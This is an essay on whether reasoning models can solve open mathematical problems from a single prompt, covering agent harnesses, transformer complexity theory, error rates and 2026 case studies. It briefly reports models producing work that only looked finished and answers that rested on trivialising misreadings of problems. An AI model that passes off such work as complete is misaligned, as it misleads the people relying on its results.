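# Will reasoning models solve hard open problems from a single prompt?

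## The forecast and the meanings of "one shot"

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Mathematicians, computer scientists and a fair number of amateurs soon began giving such models open research problems, which have no known answer, and by early 2026 some of the replies were new, correct solutions. Many of these came from repeated exchanges in which a person wrote a prompt, read the reply, pointed out an error or suggested another approach, and prompted again. The one-shot forecast is that within a few generations of models, a person will need to state a hard problem only once to receive a solution.

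Two cases from 2026 show the difference. The computer scientist Donald Knuth wanted a general way to split the edges of a three-dimensional grid whose opposite faces are joined into three closed tours that each visit every point once. His friend Filip Stappers gave the problem to Anthropic's Claude, which found a construction for grids of odd size. According to *Notes on Knuth's Hamiltonian Cycles Paper* (2026), this took 31 explorations under manual supervision, and Stappers had to restart crashed sessions and repeatedly remind Claude to record its progress. In May, an OpenAI model settled Paul Erdős's eighty-year-old question about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said in The Washington Post that a general model produced the solution without human input.

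The phrase "one shot" fits such cases badly. In machine learning, it already referred to a prompt that contains one worked example. When applied to research, it conflates working without further human messages, working without software that engineers build around the model, and working without a long series of steps. A single request can still start days of computation.

### From a token to an agent run

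A language model reads and writes text as tokens, integers that stand for words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the network's fixed layers, and it yields one token. The model adds that token to the text and runs again, so a reply of 50,000 tokens takes about 50,000 forward passes. A model call is one request and everything the model generates in reply. Most of a long reply may be reasoning tokens, in which the model tries approaches, calculates and backtracks before its final answer. Providers often hide these tokens from the user. Test-time compute is the computation used to answer a question, as opposed to training the model. The context window limits the total number of tokens in a call's prompt and reply.

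An agent run is a series of model calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the process in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software sends the model a prompt, and the model replies with either a final message or a tool request, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again, repeating this until the model replies without a tool request. Codex counts everything from the user's message to that last reply as one turn, so what the user sees as one question and one answer can include hundreds of tool calls.

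The software around the model is its scaffold, or harness. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) defines the harness as everything in a working agent except the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training. The harness therefore includes tools, memory, standing instructions and permissions. The loop in Codex is general, while Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, introduced in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), has a more specialised scaffold. One component drafts a solution, another looks for flaws in it, and a third revises it, until the checking component approves or the attempts reach a preset limit. Each component coordinates several calls to a Gemini model. A person may therefore type only two lines to start an agent run that contains many model calls, each made up of forward passes, within a scaffold that other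 people wrote.

A solution is single-prompt if the model or its agents produce it from one human message, with no further human input until they deliver it, however long they work. Human steering means sending messages during the work to choose directions, correct errors or supply ideas.

### How earlier loops moved into the model

In 2022, users wrote the loop themselves. Researchers found that models did better on hard questions if the prompt showed worked steps, or just contained the sentence "Let's think step by step". *Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training* gives the usual explanation, which is that intermediate text serves as a workspace and lets the model do more computation before it commits to an answer. But the user had to fix the plan in advance. ReAct, a method from October 2022, let the plan change in response to results. The model wrote down a thought, named an action, received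 the result and continued. Programmers ran that cycle with code outside the model. Others added procedures that sampled many solutions and took the most common answer, or saved written lessons from failed attempts for the next try.

Developers tried full autonomy too early, in the spring of 2023, with programs such as AutoGPT that gave models broad goals and let them run. McAteer explains the failures by calculating that if each step succeeds 95% of the time, a twenty-step task succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Developers went back to products that kept a person in charge of the loop.

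Training changed this. For o1, and for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, developers used reinforcement learning, mostly on problems with checkable answers, to strengthen whatever behaviour earned a reward. The models learned to write long chains of reasoning without a special prompt. Developers then trained models to use tools in the same way, inside the kind of loop that programmers had once built around them.

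The handling of long conversations is a small example of this shift, with the work passing from the user to the software and then largely to the model. When a conversation outgrows the context window, it has to be shortened. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command to get a summary; later, Bolin reports, the software did this automatically at a set length. OpenAI also trained a model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to keep working across several windows using such summaries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how the later GPT-6 Astra, playing a series of puzzle games, chose which strategy notes to carry forward and wrote them in its own compact notation. The software still has to store the notes, and however well a network is trained, it needs something outside it to run a program or search the web.

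### Whether scaffolds will disappear

In a June 2025 interview for Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who worked on o1, said he expects better models to make the scaffolds that people now build on top of reasoning models unnecessary. He based this on what happened to earlier scaffolds. Before reasoning models existed, engineers put great effort into systems that made many calls to GPT-4o and similar models to get something like reasoning. Reasoning models then needed only the question, and the extra machinery in many ways made results worse. Brown said that "the ideal harness is no harness" and advised developers not to spend six months on something that the next model may make pointless.

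This argument relies on a precedent about reasoning over minutes, which may not carry over to managing work that lasts weeks. Anthropic has published a more detailed record, in which one of its engineers describes building a harness for long programming jobs and then removing parts of it as models improved. The engineer writes that each component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as its context window filled, so the harness restarted it with a clean window and a handover note. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't do this, so the engineer removed the restarts. With Opus 4.6, the engineer also stopped dividing the work into short sprints. The engineer kept a separate planner and a separate evaluator, because without the planner the model attempted too little, and the evaluator kept finding features that looked finished but did nothing.

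Unlike Brown, that engineer concludes that the range of useful harnesses shifts rather than shrinks, because better models make some parts of a harness useless but bring harder tasks within reach of a model that has help. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* is closer to Brown on one point, which is that a model that writes code can specify its own sequence of tool calls, so the model decides what to run next instead of the harness. McAteer, who describes a repeating cycle of training, absorption and deletion, expects nearly everything in the harness to go except the parts that protect the human side, since a model that set its own permissions would in effect have no restrictions.

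*Language Models will be Scaffolds* (Zhang, 2026) argues that a scaffold can itself be a language model. In the older sense of the term, a language model is any probabilistic function from text to text, so it need not be a single neural network. Zhang's example is the Recursive Language Model, a scaffold that places a network in a programming environment where it can call itself on parts of a problem. Like any other language model, the whole system takes in text and returns text. Zhang bets that the models people use in the near future will be systems of this type.

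Brown's future and Zhang's could look identical to a user, who would make one request and get one answer. They differ on whether the network learned the procedure that produces the answer or an engineer wrote it. Brown's later lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, give Zhang's side some support. They list working times of seconds for o1, minutes for o3 and hours for the model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the entry for days and weeks is for scaffolds. The slides also give a reason why this might last. A model generates a chain of thought one token at a time, so waiting time eventually becomes the bottleneck and parallel agents become attractive. Measured effects of scaffolds vary widely. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a tripled puzzle score, while outside groups gained a single extra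 lemma from networks of models in a test covered by Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*.

### Five stages of human input

The forecast is partly about scaffolds but mainly about people. *From Formulation to Articulation* (Tian and Narayanan, 2026) divides AI-assisted research into formulation, solution, verification and articulation. For the forecast, it helps to split the solution stage in two, which gives five stages: choosing the problem, writing the prompt, steering, checking, and explaining the result.

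Choosing a problem can take very little effort. Nature reported that Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, got ChatGPT to solve Erdős problem 1196. The problem came from a collection of more than a thousand that Erdős left behind. Choosing can also be most of the work, when the hard part is seeing which question is worth asking. Under the one-shot forecast, people still choose the problem.

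The content of the prompt matters more than it seems to. When Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open, human graders found 63 technically correct answers, but 50 of those relied on a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended, often one that made it trivial. A careful prompt rules out such readings. It can also contain a partial derivation or the decisive idea, in which case the person writing it has steered the model in advance. Anyone who reports a single-prompt solution should therefore publish the prompt.

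If the forecast is right, people will no longer need to steer the model toward a solution. Tian and Narayanan distinguish direct prompting from interactive collaboration, in which people select promising directions, detect errors and reorder subtasks as the solution develops. Their definition of direct prompting allows brief follow-up messages, so it covers more than single-prompt solutions.

A solution still counts as single-prompt if someone checks it after the model delivers it. If the checker sends back an objection and the model tries again, the checking has become steering and the solution no longer counts. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (2026), which covers AI-guided proofs in a branch of analysis, lists repair among the human contributions, alongside problem selection, verification and exposition. A proof that a person had to repair in an essential step is a joint product. Lean,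 a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, can do much of the checking, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the question. Tian and Narayanan warn that this can be far from trivial.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026) argues that a proof no human can properly explain is incomplete, even if it has been formally verified. By that standard, no single prompt can finish a piece of mathematics, whatever the model returns. The forecast is easier to test if it covers only whether a model produces a correct solution.

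### The Aletheia scale

Feng and colleagues proposed grading such results on two axes, autonomy and significance, modeled on the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars. Autonomy has three grades. In "primarily human" work (H), people supply the core mathematics and the AI's part is minor. In a collaboration (C), both contribute something essential. In "essentially autonomous" work (A), the AI generates the core mathematics without essential human intervention, though people remain responsible for the paper. The significance grade doesn't depend on who or what did the work.

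| Level | Significance | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Negligible novelty | Fit for an Olympiad or an exercise for doctoral students |
| 1 | Minor novelty | New, but short of a professional research paper |
| 2 | Publishable research | A research journal in good standing |
| 3 | Major advance | One of the top five general mathematics journals |
| 4 | Landmark breakthrough | Generational importance, such as the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem |

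A result can earn grade A even if it took more than one prompt. The group's best autonomous result, a paper on constants called eigenweights that it rates A2, came from three requests in a row. A person asked about one family of algebraic groups, got a correct solution, and then asked about two more. The grade seems fair, because each request was a new problem and nobody corrected anything. But under the scale people may also fix small inaccuracies, and the grade doesn't reflect how elaborate the scaffold was. We can use the scale to judge whether steering was essential, but not to assess the rest of the forecast.

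### Three versions of the forecast

The weakest version of the forecast is only that people will stop sending messages to steer the work once it starts. Any number of agents may still run for any length of time on the single request. Solutions to hard problems would support this version if their logs contained only one human message before the answer. It would look wrong if people guiding a model kept solving problems that the same model, with the same budget, could not solve unguided.

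A stronger version of the forecast adds that hand-built scaffolds will disappear. Some loop must always execute the model's tool requests, so this can only mean that nobody will need to write the division of labour, the checking routine or the search strategy. We can test this by comparing a specialised system with the plain model and ordinary tools at equal cost. Brown is right if the two solve the same hard problems, and the Anthropic engineer is right if people soon build a harness for every new model that can do much more than the model alone.

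The strongest version is that one uninterrupted model call will be enough to solve a hard open problem, with no restarts, no second agent and no result from an outside tool. Such a solution would satisfy the weaker versions too. Evidence against this version would be hard problems that need more reasoning than a context window holds, or on which errors build up faster than the model catches them. Outsiders will struggle to verify it. Gemini Deep Think, the reasoning system beneath Aletheia, explores several ideas in parallel within what a user sees as one request. If Zhang is right, this version could come true through relabelling alone.

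The forecast also depends on what counts as "hard". A problem's age is a poor guide, since Feng and colleagues concluded that many Erdős problems had stayed open because of obscurity rather than difficulty. The mathematician Daniel Litt, in an interview with the research group Epoch AI, set a low bar for a "mildly interesting" conjecture: someone has stated it in print, at least one person really cared about it, and ideally someone has spent a few hours on it. A fair bar for the forecast is higher, perhaps a problem that several specialists have seriously tried to solve and whose solution would reach level 2, though level 3 would be a more telling test. In February 2026 Feng and colleagues knew of no autonomous result close to level 3. Three months later the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon called OpenAI's answer to Erdős's distance question "spectacular". Another measure, the time horizon,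 is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It works for problems with known solutions but not for open ones, because nobody can say how long an unsolved problem takes.

Litt also expected models of the time to settle some mildly interesting conjectures at "pass at 1 million". Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* independent attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand. Such a model would be unreliable even if each attempt began with a single prompt and needed no steering. For the same reason, counts of solved problems should be reported with the number attempted. Aletheia solved 13 of 700 problems as Erdős meant them, a rate below 2%.

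"A few generations" is even vaguer. Opus 4.6 came out only months after Opus 4.5, and the change was enough to make part of a harness redundant. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Google cut the computation Deep Think needed for a given score on Olympiad-level problems by a factor of about 100. If a generation lasts six to twelve months and "a few" means two to four, a forecast period starting in early 2026 ends between early 2027 and early 2030.

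## What theory says about long reasoning in a single call

In the strongest version of the forecast, a model solves the whole problem in a single call. Whether this is possible depends on what a network can compute by writing out long reasoning and on how often it makes errors along the way.

### Why a model has to write things down

Nearly all large language models are transformers. In a forward pass, each layer of a transformer combines information from all the tokens so far, in parallel. A longer prompt gives every layer more to process but adds no layers. When each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, a model that has to answer at once will run out of layers if the calculation is long enough. If the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result in the next pass and continue from there.

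Complexity theorists make this precise by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a network of simple gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays constant as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority, and each can take any number of inputs. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys proofs that a transformer with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ if it writes nothing before its answer.

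*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much intermediate tokens add to what a transformer can compute. In the table, *n* is the input length.

| Intermediate tokens | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most TC⁰ | Deciding which of two symbols is more common |
| About log *n* | At most L, the problems that need only a tiny working memory | No known problem that this many tokens help with |
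| Proportional to *n* | All regular languages, meaning whatever a machine with a fixed number of internal states can decide in one reading | Tracking a state through a long list of changes |
| Proportional to *n*² | Some problems on networks as well | Deciding whether a route exists along one-way links |
| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly P, the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time | Solving systems of linear equations |

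With no limit on the number of tokens, a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, the standard idealised computer with unlimited memory.

The positive results in the table apply to idealised transformers, with simplified attention and slightly altered normalisation. The limits on a single pass depend on the unproved conjecture that TC⁰ is smaller than P. In November 2026 Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), that proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

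Experiments fit the theory well. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements of a finite group. Models that wrote out the running product solved every length tested, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the product. Erasing the reasoning of open reasoning models lowered their accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points on two sets of competition mathematics problems. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, because the models had already done the sequential work and could pick out the answer in one pass.

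He and colleagues also prove that any fixed number of forward passes still amounts to a shallow circuit. A scaffold with several components therefore gains depth only if the amount they write grows with the size of the problem.

The network's fixed depth does not rule out a long derivation in a single call, because for any polynomial-time procedure, some transformer can carry it out by writing enough intermediate steps. But this only shows that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. Merrill and Sabharwal add that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is "likely intractable in practice". Research may also lie outside P. A computer can check a formal proof in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one, even when a short proof exists. Mathematicians face the same difficulty, though, so it can't explain why a model would need a mathematician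 to steer it.

### How errors accumulate

McAteer's twenty-step calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that one wrong step ruins the result. Under these assumptions, an argument of *n* steps, each right with probability *p*, succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.999, the chance of success falls to 50% at about 693 steps and to 37% at 1,000. With *p* = 0.9999, it falls to 50% at about 6,931 steps. In general, the chance of success falls to *s* after ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, so a tenfold cut in the error rate allows an argument about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

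The computer scientist Yann LeCun made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". (Autoregressive models generate each token from the ones before it.) In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw a more hopeful conclusion from the same formula. Once each step is reliable, an improvement too small to stand out on a short test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

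Their experiment requires no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, they named words and asked for a running total. Answering without reasoning tokens, Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first turn, but its accuracy fell below 50% within 15 turns. A model that stayed 99% reliable on every turn would have taken about 69 turns to fall that far.

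The models became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers put wrong totals in the conversation history. The more errors the history contained, the more likely a model was to make another at turn 100, and larger models were no less prone to this. But Qwen3 with its reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Removing the history also helped the models that did not reason.

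The researchers then measured how many words each model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude-4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, while large models that answered directly couldn't manage more than six. By the formula, GPT-5's score corresponds to roughly one error in 10,000 steps. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and its successors may do much better. But addition is easier than many proofs, because a model can add numbers in any order, while each step of a proof often depends on the last. Sinha and colleagues call improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

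Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to agents, using the research organisation METR's results on tasks timed by how long skilled people took. Ord proposed that each agent has a constant hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next minute of human working time, given success so far. Under this model, each agent has a half-life, the task length it completes half the time, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The longest task an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third as long as its half-life, and the longest it completes 99% of the time is about a seventieth as long. METR measured a wider gap in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where the task length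 agents completed 80% of the time was a quarter to a sixth of the length they completed half the time.

### Where the assumptions fail

Hamilton (2026) objected that hazards are never constant in practice, and fitted METR's data with a curve that lets the hazard change over time. Ord accepted the correction in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). The curve's shape value, which is 1 for a constant hazard and lower for a declining one, was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for humans. On a task twice as long as the one it completes half the time, an agent would then succeed about 35% of the time, and a human about 41%, compared with 25% under a constant hazard. On very short tasks, a declining hazard predicts a lower success rate than a constant one. Ord now regards estimates of the task length agents can complete with 99% reliability as deeply uncertain, because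 two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of twenty.

The apparent decline in the hazard rate may only reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose that half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and that each half has its own constant hazard. At great lengths almost all the successes come from the easy half, so the average success rate falls more slowly than a single constant hazard would predict. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length cannot show whether hazards are constant, falling or rising, because all three can produce the same curve.

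Zhao also tested whether a step is equally reliable in a short task and a long one. The task was a chain of small calculations, each using the previous result, and the 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. In 800 runs of each, the model Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right 697 times in the short task but only 573 times in the long one. Most of the drop came from longer lists of numbers in the prompt, though these added only 144 tokens. So *p* can depend on *n*, and reliability measured on short problems may overestimate reliability on long ones. However, both models in these experiments were small, and the task was artificial.

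Research steps also differ enormously in difficulty. A proof may contain hundreds of routine steps and one idea that nobody has had before. If a model has almost no chance of finding that idea, doing the routine steps more accurately won't help, and averaging *p* over all the steps obscures how likely the model is to fail.

The assumption that matters most for the forecast is that one error is fatal. People often make mistakes in long arguments, but they find many of them. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs and noticed that newer agents adapted to mistakes much better than older ones, which tended to repeat actions that had already failed.

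### What a check changes

Suppose that 1% of steps are wrong and that a check catches 90% of the errors without rejecting any correct steps. In 10,000 steps there are 100 errors, and the check catches 90 of them. Redoing those 90 steps produces about one new error, which the check will probably catch. That leaves about 10 errors in 10,000 steps, or 0.1%. An argument of 1,000 steps then succeeds about 36% of the time, compared with once in 23,000 attempts without the check.

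Frequent checks also save a great deal of work. If a perfect check examines only the finished 1,000-step argument, the model needs 23,000 complete attempts on average, or about 23 million steps. If the check examines each step, the model needs only about 1,010 steps. Real proofs fall between these cases, and the more useful lemmas a model can verify separately, the fewer steps it needs.

This arithmetic is the same wherever the check takes place. The model can check its own work by redoing a calculation in its reasoning tokens and correcting the result. The scaffold can check it with a separate call, like the one Aletheia uses to look for flaws, or with a program such as Lean. A person can also check it by reading a draft and objecting to a lemma. If people only catch errors, a good enough automatic check can replace them. But suggesting the decisive idea is a different contribution, because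 it raises the chance that a correct draft exists.

Repeated checking helps less when the checks tend to miss the same errors. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors would reduce the error rate from 1% to about 0.01%. If both miss the same errors, the rate stays at 0.1%, where the first check left it. A model that checks its own work runs this risk, because whatever made a false step look plausible during writing may make it look plausible on rereading. A grader built on the same network as the solver can also miss the solver's errors for this reason. Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to verify their answers did not fully stop earlier errors from causing later ones.

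A person or another model may have different blind spots, which is a better argument for outside help than any general claim that models can't correct themselves. With Lean, the main remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't match the question, as Gasarch (2026) also points out in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*. Further attempts at the proof would not reveal this mismatch, because they would all start from the same wrong statement.

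### Many attempts at the same problem

A model can also start again from scratch. If each of 64 independent attempts succeeds with probability *q* = 2%, all of them fail with probability 0.98⁶⁴, or about 27%, so pass@64 is about 73%. A model that nearly always fails on a single attempt can therefore produce a correct solution to most problems of this difficulty, but someone or something must still find it among the failures.

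Making 64 attempts helps only if there is a way to recognise a correct one. Picking one of them at random gives a 2% chance of success, the same as making a single attempt. Taking the most common answer works if the wrong answers differ from one another, as they may when the answer is a number. This is harder to do with proofs, because two correct proofs of the same theorem can look quite different. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting only slightly increased how long models could keep a correct running total.

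When correct proofs are rare, most of the proofs that an imperfect check accepts can be wrong. Of the 64 attempts, between one and two will be correct on average and about 63 wrong. A check that catches 90% of the wrong ones still accepts about six of them, so even if it never rejects a correct proof, only about one in six of the proofs it accepts is right. Repeated attempts therefore need a check that is very good at rejecting false proofs. Lean is such a check if the theorem is stated correctly, which makes mathematics unusually well suited to this approach.

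The pass@k formula is also inaccurate if *q* is an average over different problems. Suppose a model always solves 2% of problems and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 2%, but 64 attempts at each problem will still solve only 2% of them. Real results lie between this case and full independence. Nguyen and Fithian, whose analysis Zhao cites, found that 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. So extra attempts tend to help less than the formula predicts, and on an open problem nobody knows in advance whether *q* is 2% or zero.

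### When the work outgrows the context window

In the theorems about long reasoning, the text can grow with the problem, but real models have a fixed context window. Kolaitis and Sengupta give 256,000 tokens as an example. When a transformer simulates a computer, it keeps track of the machine's memory through the history it has written, so every step adds text even if the computation needs little memory. A long search through small cases can therefore fill the window in a single call, even though a few lines would be enough to record its progress.

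Notes and automatic summaries, like those in Codex, get around this limit. The model can then take any number of steps, as long as its notes fit in the window or it can store them in files and look them up. A series of calls can therefore carry out computations that a single call with the same window cannot.

A fresh start can also restore reliability. When Zhao gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. But Zhao supplied a result known to be correct, whereas an agent that summarises its own work may record a false lemma as proven. The next call will then build on the lemma without seeing the argument that might have exposed the mistake. The summary may also omit a failed approach that would have been useful to know about later. Checking therefore matters most just before the model discards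 its reasoning and keeps only the conclusion.

### What follows for the three versions of the forecast

Theory raises no obstacle to the weakest version of the claim, that people will stop steering the work. Anything a person types during a run is text that the model could in principle generate itself, unless it contains information the model can't obtain. Whether a person is needed depends on how likely the model is to generate it. If the model finds the decisive idea once in fifty attempts and a reliable check can identify the successful attempt, more computation can replace a hint. If the model never finds the idea, or if the check misses the same things the model does, a person may still be needed. The formulas can't give these probabilities for a real open problem.

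The stronger version, in which hand-built scaffolds disappear too, is harder to assess from theory. The error calculation depends on how many mistakes a check catches, not on whether an engineer designed the check or the model learned to perform it. Long work needs storage outside the window and a loop that starts new calls, but a general agent loop can provide both. It also needs independent checks, but a model with ordinary tools could write a proof in Lean or start a second agent with a clean context without being instructed to. Whether training will make such choices as good as an engineer's design is an empirical question.

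Theory constrains the strongest version of the claim, that one uninterrupted call will be enough, because all the work has to fit in one context window, including failed attempts and checking. If an attempt takes 20,000 tokens and succeeds 2% of the time, the model will need about a million tokens on average to succeed, even if it recognises a correct solution immediately. It can't discard the failures and start afresh, and it has to stay accurate as the text grows. Larger windows and better models would ease this constraint, and a short proof that the model finds early may already fit. Nobody can calculate beforehand how long the search will be for a given open problem.

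## Open problems solved with a person steering the model

Participants in three cases from 2026 have described the help that people gave models working on open problems. The problems were Knuth's puzzle about cycles, whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and the Riemann hypothesis. In all three, people sent messages while the model worked, but some of them contributed a great deal of mathematics and others none.

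### Knuth's cycles

In *Claude’s Cycles*, Knuth (2026) describes a problem about a directed graph, which is a set of points joined by one-way links called arcs. Each point is a triple (*i*, *j*, *k*) of whole numbers from 0 to *m* − 1, so there are *m*³ points. Three arcs leave each point, each raising a different coordinate by 1, with *m* − 1 going back to 0. The task is to find a general rule, for all *m* above 2, that divides the 3*m*³ arcs into three cycles that each pass through every point. Knuth had solved *m* = 3, and Filip Stappers had found solutions by experiment for every *m* from 4 to 16. A general rule therefore probably existed, but these solutions did not show what it was.

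Stappers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the problem in Knuth's exact wording and told it to update a file called plan.md after every program it ran, before doing anything else.

Claude first restated the problem as choosing, at each point, one of the six ways to assign the three outgoing arcs to the three cycles. Any set of choices uses every arc exactly once, so the difficulty is to make each route a single long cycle instead of several short ones. Simple formulas failed, and trying all 6²⁷ (about 10²¹) combinations for *m* = 3 was too slow. Claude then built one complete cycle that winds back and forth through the grid, but could not split the remaining arcs into two more such cycles.

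In exploration 15, Claude had a more useful idea. It sorted the points into layers according to *s*, the remainder when *i* + *j* + *k* is divided by *m*. Every arc leads from one layer to the next, so Claude could choose directions layer by layer. With this method, a search for *m* = 3 took a tenth of a second. Claude then used simulated annealing, a search method based on random changes, and found solutions for particular sizes but no general rule. After exploration 25, it wrote in its notes, "Need pure math."

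Exploration 27 came close, with three complete cycles that conflicted at only 3(*m* − 1) points, or 24 out of 729 when *m* = 9. Two explorations later, Claude showed that this approach could not work. It then went back to a solution that simulated annealing had found in exploration 20, and noticed that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. In exploration 31, Claude turned this observation into a short program that gave correct cycles for *m* = 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. The session had lasted about an hour.

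Stappers's other interventions were the restarts, which lost some of the earlier search results, and the reminders. He had to remind Claude after every two or three programs, so between ten and fifteen times in all. Knuth mentions no mathematical suggestion from Stappers during that hour, so the decisive idea seems to have been Claude's.

Claude wrote a program but did not prove that it works. Stappers tested it for every odd *m* from 3 to 101, and Knuth then proved that it works for every odd *m*. The first of the three cycles visits all *m*² points with the same *i* before *i* changes. Within the first of these blocks, *k* has gone up by 2 each time the route returns to the layer *s* = 0. Since *m* is odd, steps of 2 around a circle of *m* positions reach every position, so the route misses no points. Kim Morrison, a member of the Lean community, posted a computer-checked version of Knuth's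 proof on 4 March. Knuth also found that exactly 760 rules of the same general form work for all odd *m*. Claude needed to find only one, which may have made the problem easier than it looked.

Solving the even sizes took about another week and several other models. Claude had found separate solutions for *m* = 4, 6 and 8. When Stappers asked it to continue, it got stuck and eventually could not write and run its programs correctly. He tried again for about four hours on 2 March, this time with a technical hint to use CP-SAT, a Google solver for problems with many constraints. Solutions for single sizes then appeared within seconds, but Claude spent the last part of the session making the search faster instead of looking for a general construction.

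Two days later Ho Boon Suan, a friend of Knuth's in Singapore, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex had written a program that worked for every even *m* from 8 to 200 and for some sizes up to 2,000. Ho asked the newly released GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that the program always works and received a 14-page paper that needed no editing. The prompt included the finished algorithm and a link to Knuth's paper, so the model started with much more than the original question. Keston Aquino-Michaels, working with GPT and Claude agents that shared data, then found a considerably simpler construction for even sizes.

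### The equations of fluid motion

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid with internal friction moves, and the Euler equations do the same for a fluid without it. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a million-dollar prize, is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys the Navier–Stokes equations can "blow up", meaning that the solution breaks down after a finite time.

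Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who work in Madrid, had tried to produce such a blow-up using only an outside force on the fluid. The prize problem allows such a force, but according to Scientific American, most experts leave it out because they assume it doesn't affect whether a blow-up occurs. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa obtained blow-ups with rough forces, but the problem permits only smooth ones.

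Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, took this approach in a personal project. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) describes almost a year of work using Claude and Codex extensively, mainly with the model GPT-5.6 Sol. For most of that time, the two made slow progress as they worked through the literature and strengthened earlier results. On 15 August 2026 they found a proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force, and a week later they had verified it in Lean. A model wrote the first version, which Buckmaster found horrendous to read.

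Neither mathematician has published a count of the messages they sent. They have made clear that people chose the strategy and that its founding idea came from outside the collaboration. Buckmaster credits Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa with that idea. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, told Quanta Magazine that those two are the heroes of the story. It is much less clear who or what supplied the last step in August.

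The timing doesn't settle this either. Months of human judgement may have brought the project to a point where a model could finish it. But the models also changed during the year, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not exist when the project began. A better model might have gone from the Spanish papers to the proof in a few weeks. The next problem of this kind would probably need someone like Buckmaster under the first explanation, but not under the second.

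### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all the zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line in the complex plane, apart from a set that mathematicians already understood. If so, the number of primes up to a given size stays very close to a known estimate. On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the conjecture, found with Claude, that also covers a wider family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

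Alpöge had wanted to attack the problem since he was a student and had spent years learning tools that might be relevant. The work that led directly to the proof was much shorter, running from 6 October to 16 November according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which reprints much of Alpöge's statement. On 6 October, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, and one of them, which involved a determinant, became the starting point.

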